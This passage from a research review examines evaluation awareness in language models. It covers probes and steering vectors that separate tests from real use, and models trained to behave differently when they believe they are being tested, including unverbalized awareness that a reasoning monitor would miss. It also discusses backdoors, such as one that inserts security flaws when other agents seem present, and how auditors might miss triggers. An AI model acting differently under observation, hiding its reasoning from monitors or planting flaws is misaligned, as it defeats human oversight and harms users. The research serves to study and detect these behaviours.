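Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and origin of prompts separately. A language model rewrote real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, as exam questions. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. The study trained a standard probe only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in most earlier work, and a paired probe on all four groups.

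| Prompts | Intended context | Called a test by standard probe | Called a test by paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Test | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format in every row. Making user requests sound academic without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

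Devbunova tested the paired probe on new prompts from the same four groups, so its apparent success may not depend on the model representing being tested. Because both deployment groups came from ShareGPT and neither test group did, a probe could do well by recognising the kinds of thing ShareGPT users ask about.

The labels are also a problem, because rewriting a request as an exam question changes the evidence about its context as well as its format. Suppose half of all test prompts are multiple-choice questions, but only one in 200 user prompts is. Seeing that format should multiply the odds of a test by 100, so an ideal observer would probably also call most of the rewritten requests tests. Relying on format is reasonable in the ordinary mix of prompts, but it fails when somebody changes the mix.

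*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* asked 37 open models to distinguish tests from real use. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of them did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models did well on benchmark questions but labelled nearly all the rewritten user requests as tests.

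Even 0.622 may overstate what is left. It came from a model with one billion parameters, a size at which detection on the chat transcripts was close to chance. Another small model, Phi-4-mini, scored 0.329, which is further below chance than 0.622 is above it. Some other difference between the groups can evidently move scores well above or below chance.

### The probe that stayed above 0.98

The same study also found a probe that seemed immune to rewriting. It trained a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2 9B Instruct for SAD questions, then tested it on rewritten versions of other SAD questions. The model's own answers got worse, but the probe's hardly changed:

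| What the rewriting added | Accuracy of the model's answers | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Instructions to reason and answer in a fixed data format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| A statement that the assistant is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| That statement and a warning that training will modify a non-compliant model | 33.8% | 0.991 |

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* concludes that rewriting destroys the model's answer but leaves its internal distinction between testing and deployment intact. The result does show that a probe can still use the activations to separate the two sets of SAD questions after these additions.

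These rewrites added the same passage to test and deployment questions alike, so whatever distinguished the original questions, including their layout, was still there. The result therefore does not show that the information survives swapping the formats. On Devbunova's prompts, simpler probes built from contrasting pairs reached 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer in ten Gemma models, and 0.718 in this one. These scores are better than chance, but choosing the best of 26 or more layers favours the probe.

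The fall in accuracy also has a simple explanation. The model had just been told that it was being tested, so it classified more questions as tests. This raised its accuracy by 27.5 points on test questions and lowered it by 57 points on deployment questions. If the probe measures the model's belief about its own situation, the statement about testing should have shifted the reading for every question. AUROC cannot reveal an equal shift across all questions, because it depends only on the order of the readings. For example, if deployment questions score 1 and test questions score 3, adding 3 to both leaves the AUROC unchanged. Comparing the average reading before and after the statement would be more informative.

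So the probe at best detects where a question came from. A difference-of-means probe on these questions also stayed near chance, so the information that separates them is not simply the direction between the two groups' average activations, which researchers usually use for steering.

### What random vectors did

Steering one layer at a time had little effect on detection in three models. For a stronger intervention, the study added a vector to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 and compared it with random vectors. On the chat transcripts, the results were:

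| Vector added | Test transcripts called tests | Real transcripts called tests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0.676 |
| Learned, towards deployment | 51.8% | 46.3% | 0.601 |
| Random, same strength | 84.9% | 78.6% | 0.608 |
| Learned, towards evaluation | 85.2% | 82.8% | 0.552 |
| Random, same strength | 71.0% | 57.5% | 0.685 |

When steering away from evaluation, a random vector reduced the AUROC almost as much as the learned one did, so the study's claim that random controls reproduced none of the effects holds only for steering towards evaluation. The learned vector's effect on the model's verdicts is better evidence, because it moved them in the intended direction both times. It changed the share of real transcripts that the model called tests by 20.8 and 15.7 points, compared with 11.5 and 9.6 points for the random vectors. This advantage is real but modest, and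 testing more random vectors would show how unusual it is.

Steering towards evaluation also raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while a random vector lowered it by 2.5. But across 35 models, a note saying that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average, and a note saying that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. If compliance depended on one scale from "real" to "test", these two notes should have moved it in opposite directions. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including a 30-point rise in Qwen2 7B. A model might treat a hypothetical request as harmless but take more care with a graded one, though both suggest a test.

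The cues also vary between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, models with fewer than five billion parameters cited layout or artificial-looking details in over 90 per cent of their explanations for calling a prompt a test. At around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60 per cent, and about 35 per cent of explanations cited the purpose of the question or a remembered benchmark. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their verdicts, but steering also suggests a difference between smaller and larger models. It changed the verdict on 16 to 24 per cent of prompts in the three smallest models and 39 to 41 per cent in the two largest.

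### What training adds

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used contrasting prompts with more similar formats. It built its direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, a method taken from Hua and colleagues. The direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations, although it was built from neither. This separation is harder to explain by format alone, but the test sets still differed in topic, style and length.

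The study then checked whether models mentioned being tested. It collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and had another model score them from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). In every model, at least 93.9 per cent of answers scored 0. A prompt's score also correlated only weakly with the probe's reading, at most 0.188 in any model, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated more strongly than the probe.

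This is weaker evidence than it seems of a gap between the model's internal representations and what it writes. All the prompts came from the same benchmark, so awareness may have varied little between them, and nearly all the scores were zero. A mixture of tests and real requests would make any correlation easier to detect.

Steering towards evaluation made models talk about tests, raising the average score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B. But a vector computed from prompts that mention an evaluator could make a model talk about evaluators without changing what it infers about its situation.

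Olmo3's developers released versions from several stages of training, so researchers could also see when the signal develops. The base models already separated test prompts from real ones. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example responses, improved the separation and changed the direction. The cosine similarity between the base and finetuned directions was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. After that, the direction hardly changed, with similarities of at least 0.998 between later stages.

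| Stage of training | Answers with some stated awareness, Olmo3 7B | Olmo3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised finetuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Supervised finetuning therefore seems to sharpen a distinction learned in pretraining. Its effect on steering is less consistent. Steering became steadily more effective in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it worked best on the base version, weakened after finetuning and partly recovered with reasoning training.

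### A model that writes type hints when tested

None of these models had a behaviour that researchers knew to depend on recognising a test. Hua and colleagues gave Llama Nemotron 49B such a behaviour, so their experiment is the closest match to a toy study. According to *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, their version of the model writes type hints (optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment, and treats any interaction with a fictional company, Wood Labs, as an evaluation.

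Hua and colleagues instilled these habits by training the model on invented documents that described them, then finetuning it further. They took their steering vector from the model before this training. Adding the vector in the direction of deployment made the model use type hints less during evaluation.

It matters that the vector came from the original model, because a vector taken from the finished model might have represented only "write type hints". The original model had no link between type hints and tests, so its vector had to work through a distinction the model already made between evaluators and users. Similarly, in the small networks of Bruijns and colleagues, finetuning attached a refusal to the pathway that already distinguished two rules. But the invented documents stated the rule in words, and a switch learned from explicit statements about evaluation may be easier to influence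 with a vector built from similar statements.

Because the type hints are visible, they can also reveal awareness that a model does not express. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams repeatedly resampled the reasoning of such models until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. Type hints were still more common in evaluation, with a gap of 7.0 per cent in the Nemotron model and 65.3 per cent in a smaller Qwen3.5 model, so a monitor that checked only the reasoning would have missed the switch. Probes trained on contexts with no code distinguished evaluation from deployment in the responses to coding tasks, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen3.5 model.

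### Steering without detection

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) extended this design beyond coding. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents about the X100 series, a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training removed talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning. The sign then served as a label for each prompt, and methods built on the original model contained no information about its meaning.

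Like Hua and colleagues, they took a steering vector from the original model and applied it to the trained model. The table shows how often the trained model produced the sign after a system prompt identified it as an X100 model.

| What was added | MMLU (exam questions) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | WildChat (real conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| "Evaluation" in the system prompt | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
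| "Deployment" in the system prompt | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| "Not an evaluation" in the system prompt | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Steering towards evaluation | 99.9% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Steering towards deployment | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering had a large effect on harmful requests and real conversations, but it could not stop the sign on most exam questions. "Deployment" and "not an evaluation" were also not interchangeable. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be being evaluated. Another reason may be that the invented documents tied the sign to the word "evaluation", so a flat denial switches off the rule directly.

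The vector that steered best was nearly useless as a detector. Just before the model began to reason, the vector predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.485 across four sets of prompts. The best of ten probes, trained on the original model's reasoning, reached 0.661. A lens that translates internal states into words reached 0.717, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. Each was at or close to chance on at least one set.

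One of the more impressive results, the steering direction's score of 0.931 on BBH (a set of reasoning problems), was misleading. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

A detector could still be good despite these results, because the sign is an imperfect record of what the model recognised. The sign tended to appear with cues typical of exam questions, which the original model had often remarked on. It was slightly less common where the original model had remarked on the purpose of a request, for example by suspecting that the user was probing its limits. The original model made most of those remarks on safety benchmarks, where the finished model rarely produced the sign. A detector that correctly identified this second kind of recognition could therefore fail the test.

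### What the laboratories' system cards add

Laboratories' reports on new models mostly measure evaluation awareness by how often a model says it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a survey of these reports, puts the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10 to 15 per cent in behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent in earlier models. A fall in this rate is hard to interpret, since a model may recognise fewer tests or mention fewer of those it recognises.

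In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models about it after the interaction, detection rose from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The question may have prompted Opus 4.6 to notice cues it had not considered earlier, so the second measure cannot establish that it recognised the test at the time.

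*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, showed that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its reasoning. If so, the separation that Montoya and colleagues produced artificially also occurs in a model that nobody trained to show it.

It is less clear that another laboratory could use the same directions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested nine contrasts on Kimi-K2.5, the open model that mentioned tests most often in the paper's survey. Of the four contrasts taken from Claude model cards, only fiction versus reality transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new contrast, based on nudging the model to consider whether it was being evaluated, could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harmful behaviour at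 every strength. Harmfulness therefore does not simply rise or fall with the awareness these directions control.

The paper also split the usual test-versus-deployment direction into two parts in a model trained to behave differently when tested. The context probe represented the situation, and the behaviour probe represented the choice of action. Steering with the context probe increased test-like behaviour without a proportional increase in talk about tests. The split between context and behaviour matches the one between the middle and late layers of the toy Markov network. A researcher who averages over whole responses could easily mix the two parts.

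### One variable or several?

The best argument for a single variable is that directions found in one setting also work in others. A direction built from 16 pairs of simple statements separates real benchmarks from real conversations in six models. A vector extracted before a model learns a habit can control that habit afterwards, whether the habit is writing type hints or a section sign. These results would be unlikely if the contrasts had nothing in common. A model could also learn a general concept of testing from the many discussions of tests and exams in pretraining text, and later training could build on that concept.

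The evidence that evaluation awareness involves several variables is that supposed measures of it disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared six measures across models and found only one significant correlation among 15 pairs. Models that were better at detecting tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (correlation −0.79). Test detection was unrelated to models' scores on Devbunova's prompts or to how well a probe could read their activations. The low correlations alone don't establish that there are several variables, because most models scored close to chance on Devbunova's prompts, which leaves little real variation to correlate.

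Differences within one model are more informative. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3 32B's remarks about being tested into remarks about capability tests and remarks about safety tests. Compliance with requests was 24 to 46 points higher when the model described the test as one of capability. Two models could therefore mention tests equally often but behave very differently because they mentioned different kinds of test.

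One vector can still appear to work when there are two variables. Suppose x is 1 when a prompt looks like an exam, y is 1 when it mentions that an evaluator is present, and both are 0 in an ordinary conversation. If the test prompts have both cues, subtracting the average for ordinary conversations from the average for test prompts gives (1, 1). Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, however many variables differ. A prompt with only one cue scores halfway along the (1, 1) direction, and steering along it raises both variables.

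The same example could explain why Donnelly and colleagues' best steering vector was such a poor detector. Statements about evaluators differ in y but not in x, so the vector built from them is (0, 1). If the section sign appears whenever x + y reaches 1, adding this vector produces the sign on ordinary requests. An exam question also produces the sign, but through x, so its projection onto the vector is zero. The choice of layers could also explain the poor detection, since they steered at six layers and read the signal at one.

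The toy method suggests a direct test for more than one variable. A researcher would collect matched prompts for four situations, such as ordinary use, a capability test, a safety test and a fictional scenario, and compute a centred average for each. If the model represents only how test-like a situation is, the four averages should lie roughly on a line. If it represents four separate possibilities, they can spread over three dimensions. The researcher could then keep the prompt the same and replace the state for a capability test with the state for an equally obvious safety test. This should change nothing if there is a single variable, but if there are several, the model's compliance should change even though it still represents the situation as a test.

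## Where do scale and mixed contexts break the analogy?

Some of the geometry found in toy models also appears in real language models. Yan and colleagues looked for it in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as translating English into French or giving a word's opposite. Each prompt contained 20 worked examples followed by a new word. Yan and colleagues read the residual stream at the colon after that word, where the model is about to answer.

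At each model's best layer, roughly halfway through the network, the 12 task vectors explained 51 to 70 per cent of the variation in the states. Yan and colleagues also fitted a blend of five task vectors and checked whether the largest weight fell on the right task. It did so 18 to 32 per cent of the time after one example, about chance, but at least 97 per cent of the time after four and every time after 20.

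They then altered the tasks, for example by asking for the answer spelled backwards. In 11 of the models, the task vectors explained at most 12 per cent of the variation on these altered tasks. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where they explained 41 per cent. But they also explained 38 per cent of the variation on ordinary prose with no task, so in this model they seem to capture something common to all its states.

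This evidence is weaker than the toy results because Yan and colleagues did not intervene in these models. The geometry also did not track accuracy. Gemma 3 4B had the highest median accuracy on the tasks, 80 per cent, while Llama 3 8B showed the usual pattern with a median accuracy of 8 per cent. Either some models recognised tasks they could not do, or the scoring missed many right answers because it looked only at the first token. We also cannot confirm that the altered tasks were new to these models, since backwards spelling surely occurs in web text. Any thirteenth task might have fallen mostly outside the space spanned by the first 12 vectors.

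### Contexts missing from the list

In the toy networks, researchers can guarantee that a task did not occur in training. Yan and colleagues took the networks trained on three main tasks and a pool of rarer ones, and tested them on new tasks. When the pool was small, a network treated a new die as a blend of the dice from its training. Networks trained with a large pool instead predicted from running statistics, such as how often each face had come up, which works for any die.

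Three task vectors cannot represent every new die. They span a plane, where two numbers specify a position, but describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five. Yan and colleagues prove a more general version of this for networks in which small changes in the state cause only small changes in the prediction. If new tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, such a network must move its states away from that span to predict them well.

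To find where the network handles new tasks, they searched for the few directions that, when suppressed, most damaged its predictions on the rare tasks. They then suppressed either the task plane or these directions. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each intervention removed.

| Network | Suppressing the task plane: known tasks | Suppressing the task plane: new tasks | Suppressing the other directions: known tasks | Suppressing the other directions: new tasks |
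|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This pattern is called a double dissociation because each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other. Suppressing the same number of random directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2 to 3 per cent. As before, the interventions subtracted more than the whole component, so the contrast between columns is more informative than the exact figures.

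The directions for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the task plane in this experiment because Yan and colleagues searched only among orthogonal ones. They later repeated the search in the Markov network without that restriction. From layer 2 onwards, the new directions' overlap with the task plane was between 0.4 and 2.5 per cent, compared with an average of about 1.6 per cent for random directions in a space of 128 dimensions. "Nearly orthogonal" therefore means about as much overlap as chance would give. Training still produced this separation, since the overlap early in training was five to nine times the chance level.

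This is a problem for an auditor who fits task vectors to three known contexts. On a fourth context, the weights still sum to one, so the method describes the state as a blend of the three, and the blend may look sensible. In the Markov network, the transition statistics of a new chain explained 49 per cent of the variation in the state's position in the task plane, so that position partly reflected which known chains the new one resembled. But suppressing the plane hardly affected predictions for new chains. A probe fitted to known contexts could therefore give a meaningful reading of a variable the model barely uses.

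The part of the state that the known vectors don't explain gives some warning, but it can also be large for ordinary reasons. In the persona experiment, the vectors explained little of the variation between short lists, even though every statement came from a known persona.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Whether a task gets its own vector depends partly on how many tasks the network has to learn. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of Markov chains, K:

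| Number of chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below K₁*, about 94 | It memorises the chains without first learning to count transitions. |
| Between K₁* and K₂* | It learns to count transitions, then memorises the chains if training lasts long enough. |
| Above K₂*, about 7,000 | It counts transitions and never changes to memorising. |

The lower threshold comes from a race between two circuits. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a blend:

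prediction = θ × counting prediction + (1 − θ) × memorising prediction

Training raises θ when counting gives the correct next state a higher probability than memorising does. Each circuit also learns at a rate proportional to its weight in the blend, so an early lead tends to grow. If θ reaches 0.8, for example, the counting circuit has four times the weight of the memorising one. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but the memorising circuit takes longer with more chains.

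Two experiments support this account. Slowing the learning of the attention pattern required for counting roughly doubled K₁*, and giving the memorising circuit each chain's true identity raised it about tenfold. Chance also matters near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed the counting circuit early, and the others did not form it within 50,000 training steps. Two models trained on the same distribution of tasks can therefore end up with different mechanisms.

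The upper threshold, K₂*, is an extrapolation, but it seems to reflect limited capacity. The delay between learning to count and starting to memorise grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂* − K)², where K is the number of chains. If K₂* is 7,000, the delay is about four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and about 36 times as long for 6,000. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000. In a simplified model, the threshold rose steeply with the size of the pooled vector and fell tenfold when the decoder had one fewer hidden layer, while the encoder made little difference. The difficulty therefore seems to be turning a chain's identity into its transition probabilities, rather than recognising the chain.

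Large numbers of tasks also make the weights on task vectors ambiguous. With three vectors in 128 dimensions, each point in their plane corresponds to only one blend. But the 128 chains in Gibson and colleagues' 64-dimensional residual stream cannot all have independent vectors, so many different blends would fit the same state. If only a few tasks are plausible at a time, a method that favours blends of few vectors might still find the right one. Sparse autoencoders are based on the same idea. The comparison of 12 language models used at most 12 vectors at once, so this problem did not arise.

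When all chains are equally common, raising the number of tasks, K, also leaves less training data for each. Yan and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. When the rare chains shared 10 per cent of the training data, the network changed from task vectors to counting at about 150 rare chains. When the rare chains' share grew with their number, so that each kept the same amount of data, the change did not occur with any number up to 256. Widening the network from 32 to 512 dimensions moved the change from about 30 rare chains to about 390 but did not prevent it. They conclude that the amount of data per task, not the number of tasks itself, drives the transition.

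Their own figures suggest that the number of tasks may still matter. In one run, 1,024 rare chains made up 80 per cent of the data, so each chain had the same share as it would if 128 chains made up 10 per cent. The network with 1,024 rare chains clearly favoured counting, but interpolating between the other runs suggests that one with 128 would still slightly favour task vectors. The main chains were also much less common in the 1,024-chain run, which could explain some of the difference.

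By this analogy, a model would memorise a heavily trained backdoor. Gaperon's French trigger, for example, appeared in 25,600 samples, always with the same phrase and the same change of language. But the memorising and counting circuits may not compete here. A network can predict an unfamiliar Markov chain by counting, whereas nothing in an English document suggests that three Latin words should lead to French. The model has to memorise that link, so the amount of data may determine whether it learns the switch, but not which mechanism it uses.

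A model is less likely to form a dedicated vector for a rare natural context. Suppose a beekeeper asks for help with a dispute over a neighbour's pesticide. The model may have seen few similar requests, all different in their details, but it can respond well without a vector for disputes about bees because the text itself indicates what kind of answer is appropriate. However, natural contexts have features in common, unlike randomly drawn chains, so many rare cases could together teach the model a broader category such as legal advice. The model could likewise learn a category for tests, which may be common in the training data as a group even if any one benchmark is rare.

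Variety within a single task can also affect what a network learns. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, came before each appearance. The network could therefore find the token to copy either by matching the trigger or from its position alone. They proved that the outcome depends on how varied ℓ is, measured by

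R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all values of ℓ

where q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with that value. If ℓ is always the same, R is 1. If it is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 14, R is about 0.24, and for 10 to 29 it is about 0.09. When R is low enough, the network learns to match the trigger. When R is too high, it relies on position and fails on some sequences where the trigger appears elsewhere. The threshold falls as the number of different triggers rises.

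The proof covers only a one-layer network that receives the previous token's identity as part of its input and is trained with one large step on each of two weight matrices. Still, it suggests how an auditor could miss a backdoor. If a planted phrase always appeared in the first line of the system prompt during training, the model might respond to it only there. An auditor who guessed the phrase but put it in a user's message would then see no change.

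### States that keep the whole history

A memorising Markov network can average its evidence because the order of the transitions doesn't matter. Yan and colleagues also tested a case where order does matter. They took balanced strings of 20 brackets, of which there are 16,796, and scattered each string's brackets, in order, through a sequence of random numbers. Two networks that have received the same brackets in a different order may be at quite different points in a string.

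Together, the identity of the string and its last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the network's state at points where a bracket had to be matched with a distant one, but nearly all of it elsewhere. The average state for a string is therefore a poor guide to the state at those difficult points.

The network kept much more detail than a running count of unclosed brackets. The count left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with about 3 per cent for the full sequence of brackets so far. The count doesn't distinguish between beginnings such as "(()(" and "((()", which both leave two brackets open. After seven brackets, there are 35 possible sequences but only four possible counts.

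The network may not have needed that detail. If every balanced string is equally likely, the count and the number of brackets seen so far determine the ideal prediction for the next bracket. The experiment therefore shows that this network's state was not a compact summary, but it doesn't rule one out. Even if researchers knew the ideal summary of a conversation, they still wouldn't know what a language model stores.

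A conversation can have a similar structure when a user gives an agent permission to delete some files, withdraws it for one folder and later restores it. Averaging over all conversations that mention permission would mix cases where the model is allowed to delete a file with cases where it isn't. A researcher could still find a direction for "permission currently holds", because the model's state can contain such a direction even if it varies in many other ways. But they would need to label each example by whether permission holds after the whole exchange, rather than by the individual statements in it.

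### When two conditions must combine

All these toy sequences have one latent task, while a real prompt can meet several conditions at once. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has access to tools (A) and believes that nobody is watching (B), and B holds in 1 per cent of prompts regardless of A. When both conditions hold, the activations shift by a vector s. A researcher who subtracts the average state without A from the average state with A gets

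0.01 × s + any separate effect of A

Only about ten in 1,000 prompts with tools would show the effect researchers are looking for. Averaging over all 1,000 shrinks the effect to about 1 per cent of its size, and ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide it.

If the behaviour occurs only when exactly one of two conditions holds, averaging can hide it completely. The table shows how often the behaviour occurs when each condition holds independently in half the prompts.

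| | B absent | B present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A present | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing prompts with and without A shows no difference, and neither does comparing prompts with and without B. Comparing all four combinations of A and B reveals the rule, because adding A raises the rate by 100 points when B is absent and lowers it by 100 when B is present. This is the kind of interaction that Yan and colleagues measured between task and token. Testing for it requires many more comparisons as the number of suspected conditions grows. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 1,024 combinations if any number of conditions may interact.

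The combined condition may still have a simple internal representation. A network could compute in its early layers whether exactly one of A and B holds, then store the result as a single direction. Averaging over prompts that produce the behaviour would find that direction, but a researcher who doesn't know the behaviour can't select those prompts. Some features may not correspond to a single direction. Language models seem to represent the days of the week as a circle, which has no direction that means "later in the week" because Sunday lies next to Monday.

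Some evidence from language models suggests that the effect of one condition depends on another. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models short descriptions of a graph with three points, stating which of three arrows between them were present. In one test, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, both further trained on graph questions, had to identify whether two particular arrows were both present.

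Mohapatra and Bassett measured how an attention head's output changed when one arrow went from absent to present. They then added that change in two contexts, one with the other arrow and one without it. When the other arrow was present, a later head's average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. The same intervention can therefore have different effects depending on what else is in the prompt.

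But this dependence is modest. Measured by size rather than squared size, the responses were about 18 and 24 per cent larger. A head that recognised only the combination would hardly respond when the second arrow was absent. The models probably combine the two facts partly in other components, and the result might differ in models without the additional training.

### One head, different roles

Researchers often label a component by what it responds to, such as calling a head a trigger detector. Such a label can be fairly stable in a small network trained for one kind of problem. Mohapatra and Bassett tested whether it is stable in five language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the facts about the graph the same and changed only the question, asking either whether a two-step path existed or whether there was a direct arrow.

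They pushed the output of one head in both directions and measured how later parts of the network responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the effect of an early head on a later one more than doubled when the question changed, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their standardised scale. The early head's effect on another head went from −0.0145 to 0.0010. Changing the question also altered the pattern of effects in the other four models.

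Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task inside Gemma and Qwen without changing the prompt. The models, which had no additional training, had to say whether a numbered fact described a present arrow. Mohapatra and Bassett computed the average difference between the states for "read fact 2" and "read fact 1", and added or subtracted it at an early layer. Both models switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the correct answer on all 512 where they were the same. Random edits changed none of the answers.

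In this narrow setting, a difference of averages controls the task as cleanly as in any toy network, but the individual heads are harder to describe. After the edit, one of the later heads responded mainly to fact 2, although the written question still asked about fact 1. The share of its response due to fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. A researcher who examined this head under only one question would have labelled it a detector for that question's fact, and the label would have been wrong under the other question.

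Testing the heads one at a time would not have revealed how the switch worked either. When Mohapatra and Bassett left the edit in place but restored a single head to its original output, they reversed at most 1.6 per cent of the change in the answer scores. The models' inferred task was easier to control through the whole state at an early layer than through any single head the researchers tested. A list of components and their roles compiled on benchmark questions may therefore also be wrong for a model in use.

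Context matters more in some models than in others. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a later head would respond to a change in a graph fact, using measurements either from the matching task state or averaged over both task states. Compared with the averaged measurements, the matched ones reduced the squared error by 54 per cent in Gemma but by only 5 per cent in Qwen.

### Inferring a setting from many cues

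A language model may infer its situation from an open-ended range of cues. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to write secure code when it seemed to be working alone and to insert a security flaw when it seemed to be part of a system with other AI agents. The cues varied between prompts, which might describe the task as delegated by another agent or the output as something an agent would use.

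They tested the model on 18 programming tasks that had not appeared in training, six times in each condition. Their main comparison varied the setting and whether the prompt promised that a human would review the code:

| Setting described in the prompt | Human review promised | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0% with flaws | 0% |
| Several agents | 97% | About 100% |

Whether the model inserted flaws depended almost entirely on the setting, so a lack of oversight alone was not the trigger. In a separate control for vocabulary, the prompt used the jargon of multi-agent systems but described a single agent, and the model inserted no flaws. The training data may have included prompts of this kind. If so, the control shows that the model learned to ignore the jargon, but not that it would have done so without that training.

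Wang and Mannby also held back five kinds of cue from training, such as log messages from other agents or a note that the model was one of several copies. When tested on these cues, a model trained on nine other kinds inserted flaws 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.5 per cent for a model trained on only three. The second model had evidently learned something narrower than "several agents are involved", although that description would have fitted all its training examples. It also had fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the variety of cues from that of the amount of data.

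The first model's success with new cues suggests that different cues feed into a common internal state, but Wang and Mannby did not examine activations. A test modelled on the toy transformer work would compute the average difference in activations between multi-agent and single-agent prompts for some kinds of cue, then check whether moving the state along that direction changed the code when the prompt used another kind. The experiments also covered only two related models, and the prompts only described other agents. Nobody has tested whether the switch works when real agents exchange messages with the model.

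In a final experiment, another AI model acted as an auditor and examined 36 unlabelled outputs from various conditions. The auditor said that the model behind the outputs had a hidden policy in all ten trials with the backdoored model, but also in nine of ten with a clean one. It distinguished the two models far better when describing the trigger, since it named the multi-agent setting in nine trials with the backdoored model and in none with the clean one. However, the sample was chosen to include both settings, and outputs from the single-agent setting alone would have contained no flaws for the auditor to explain.
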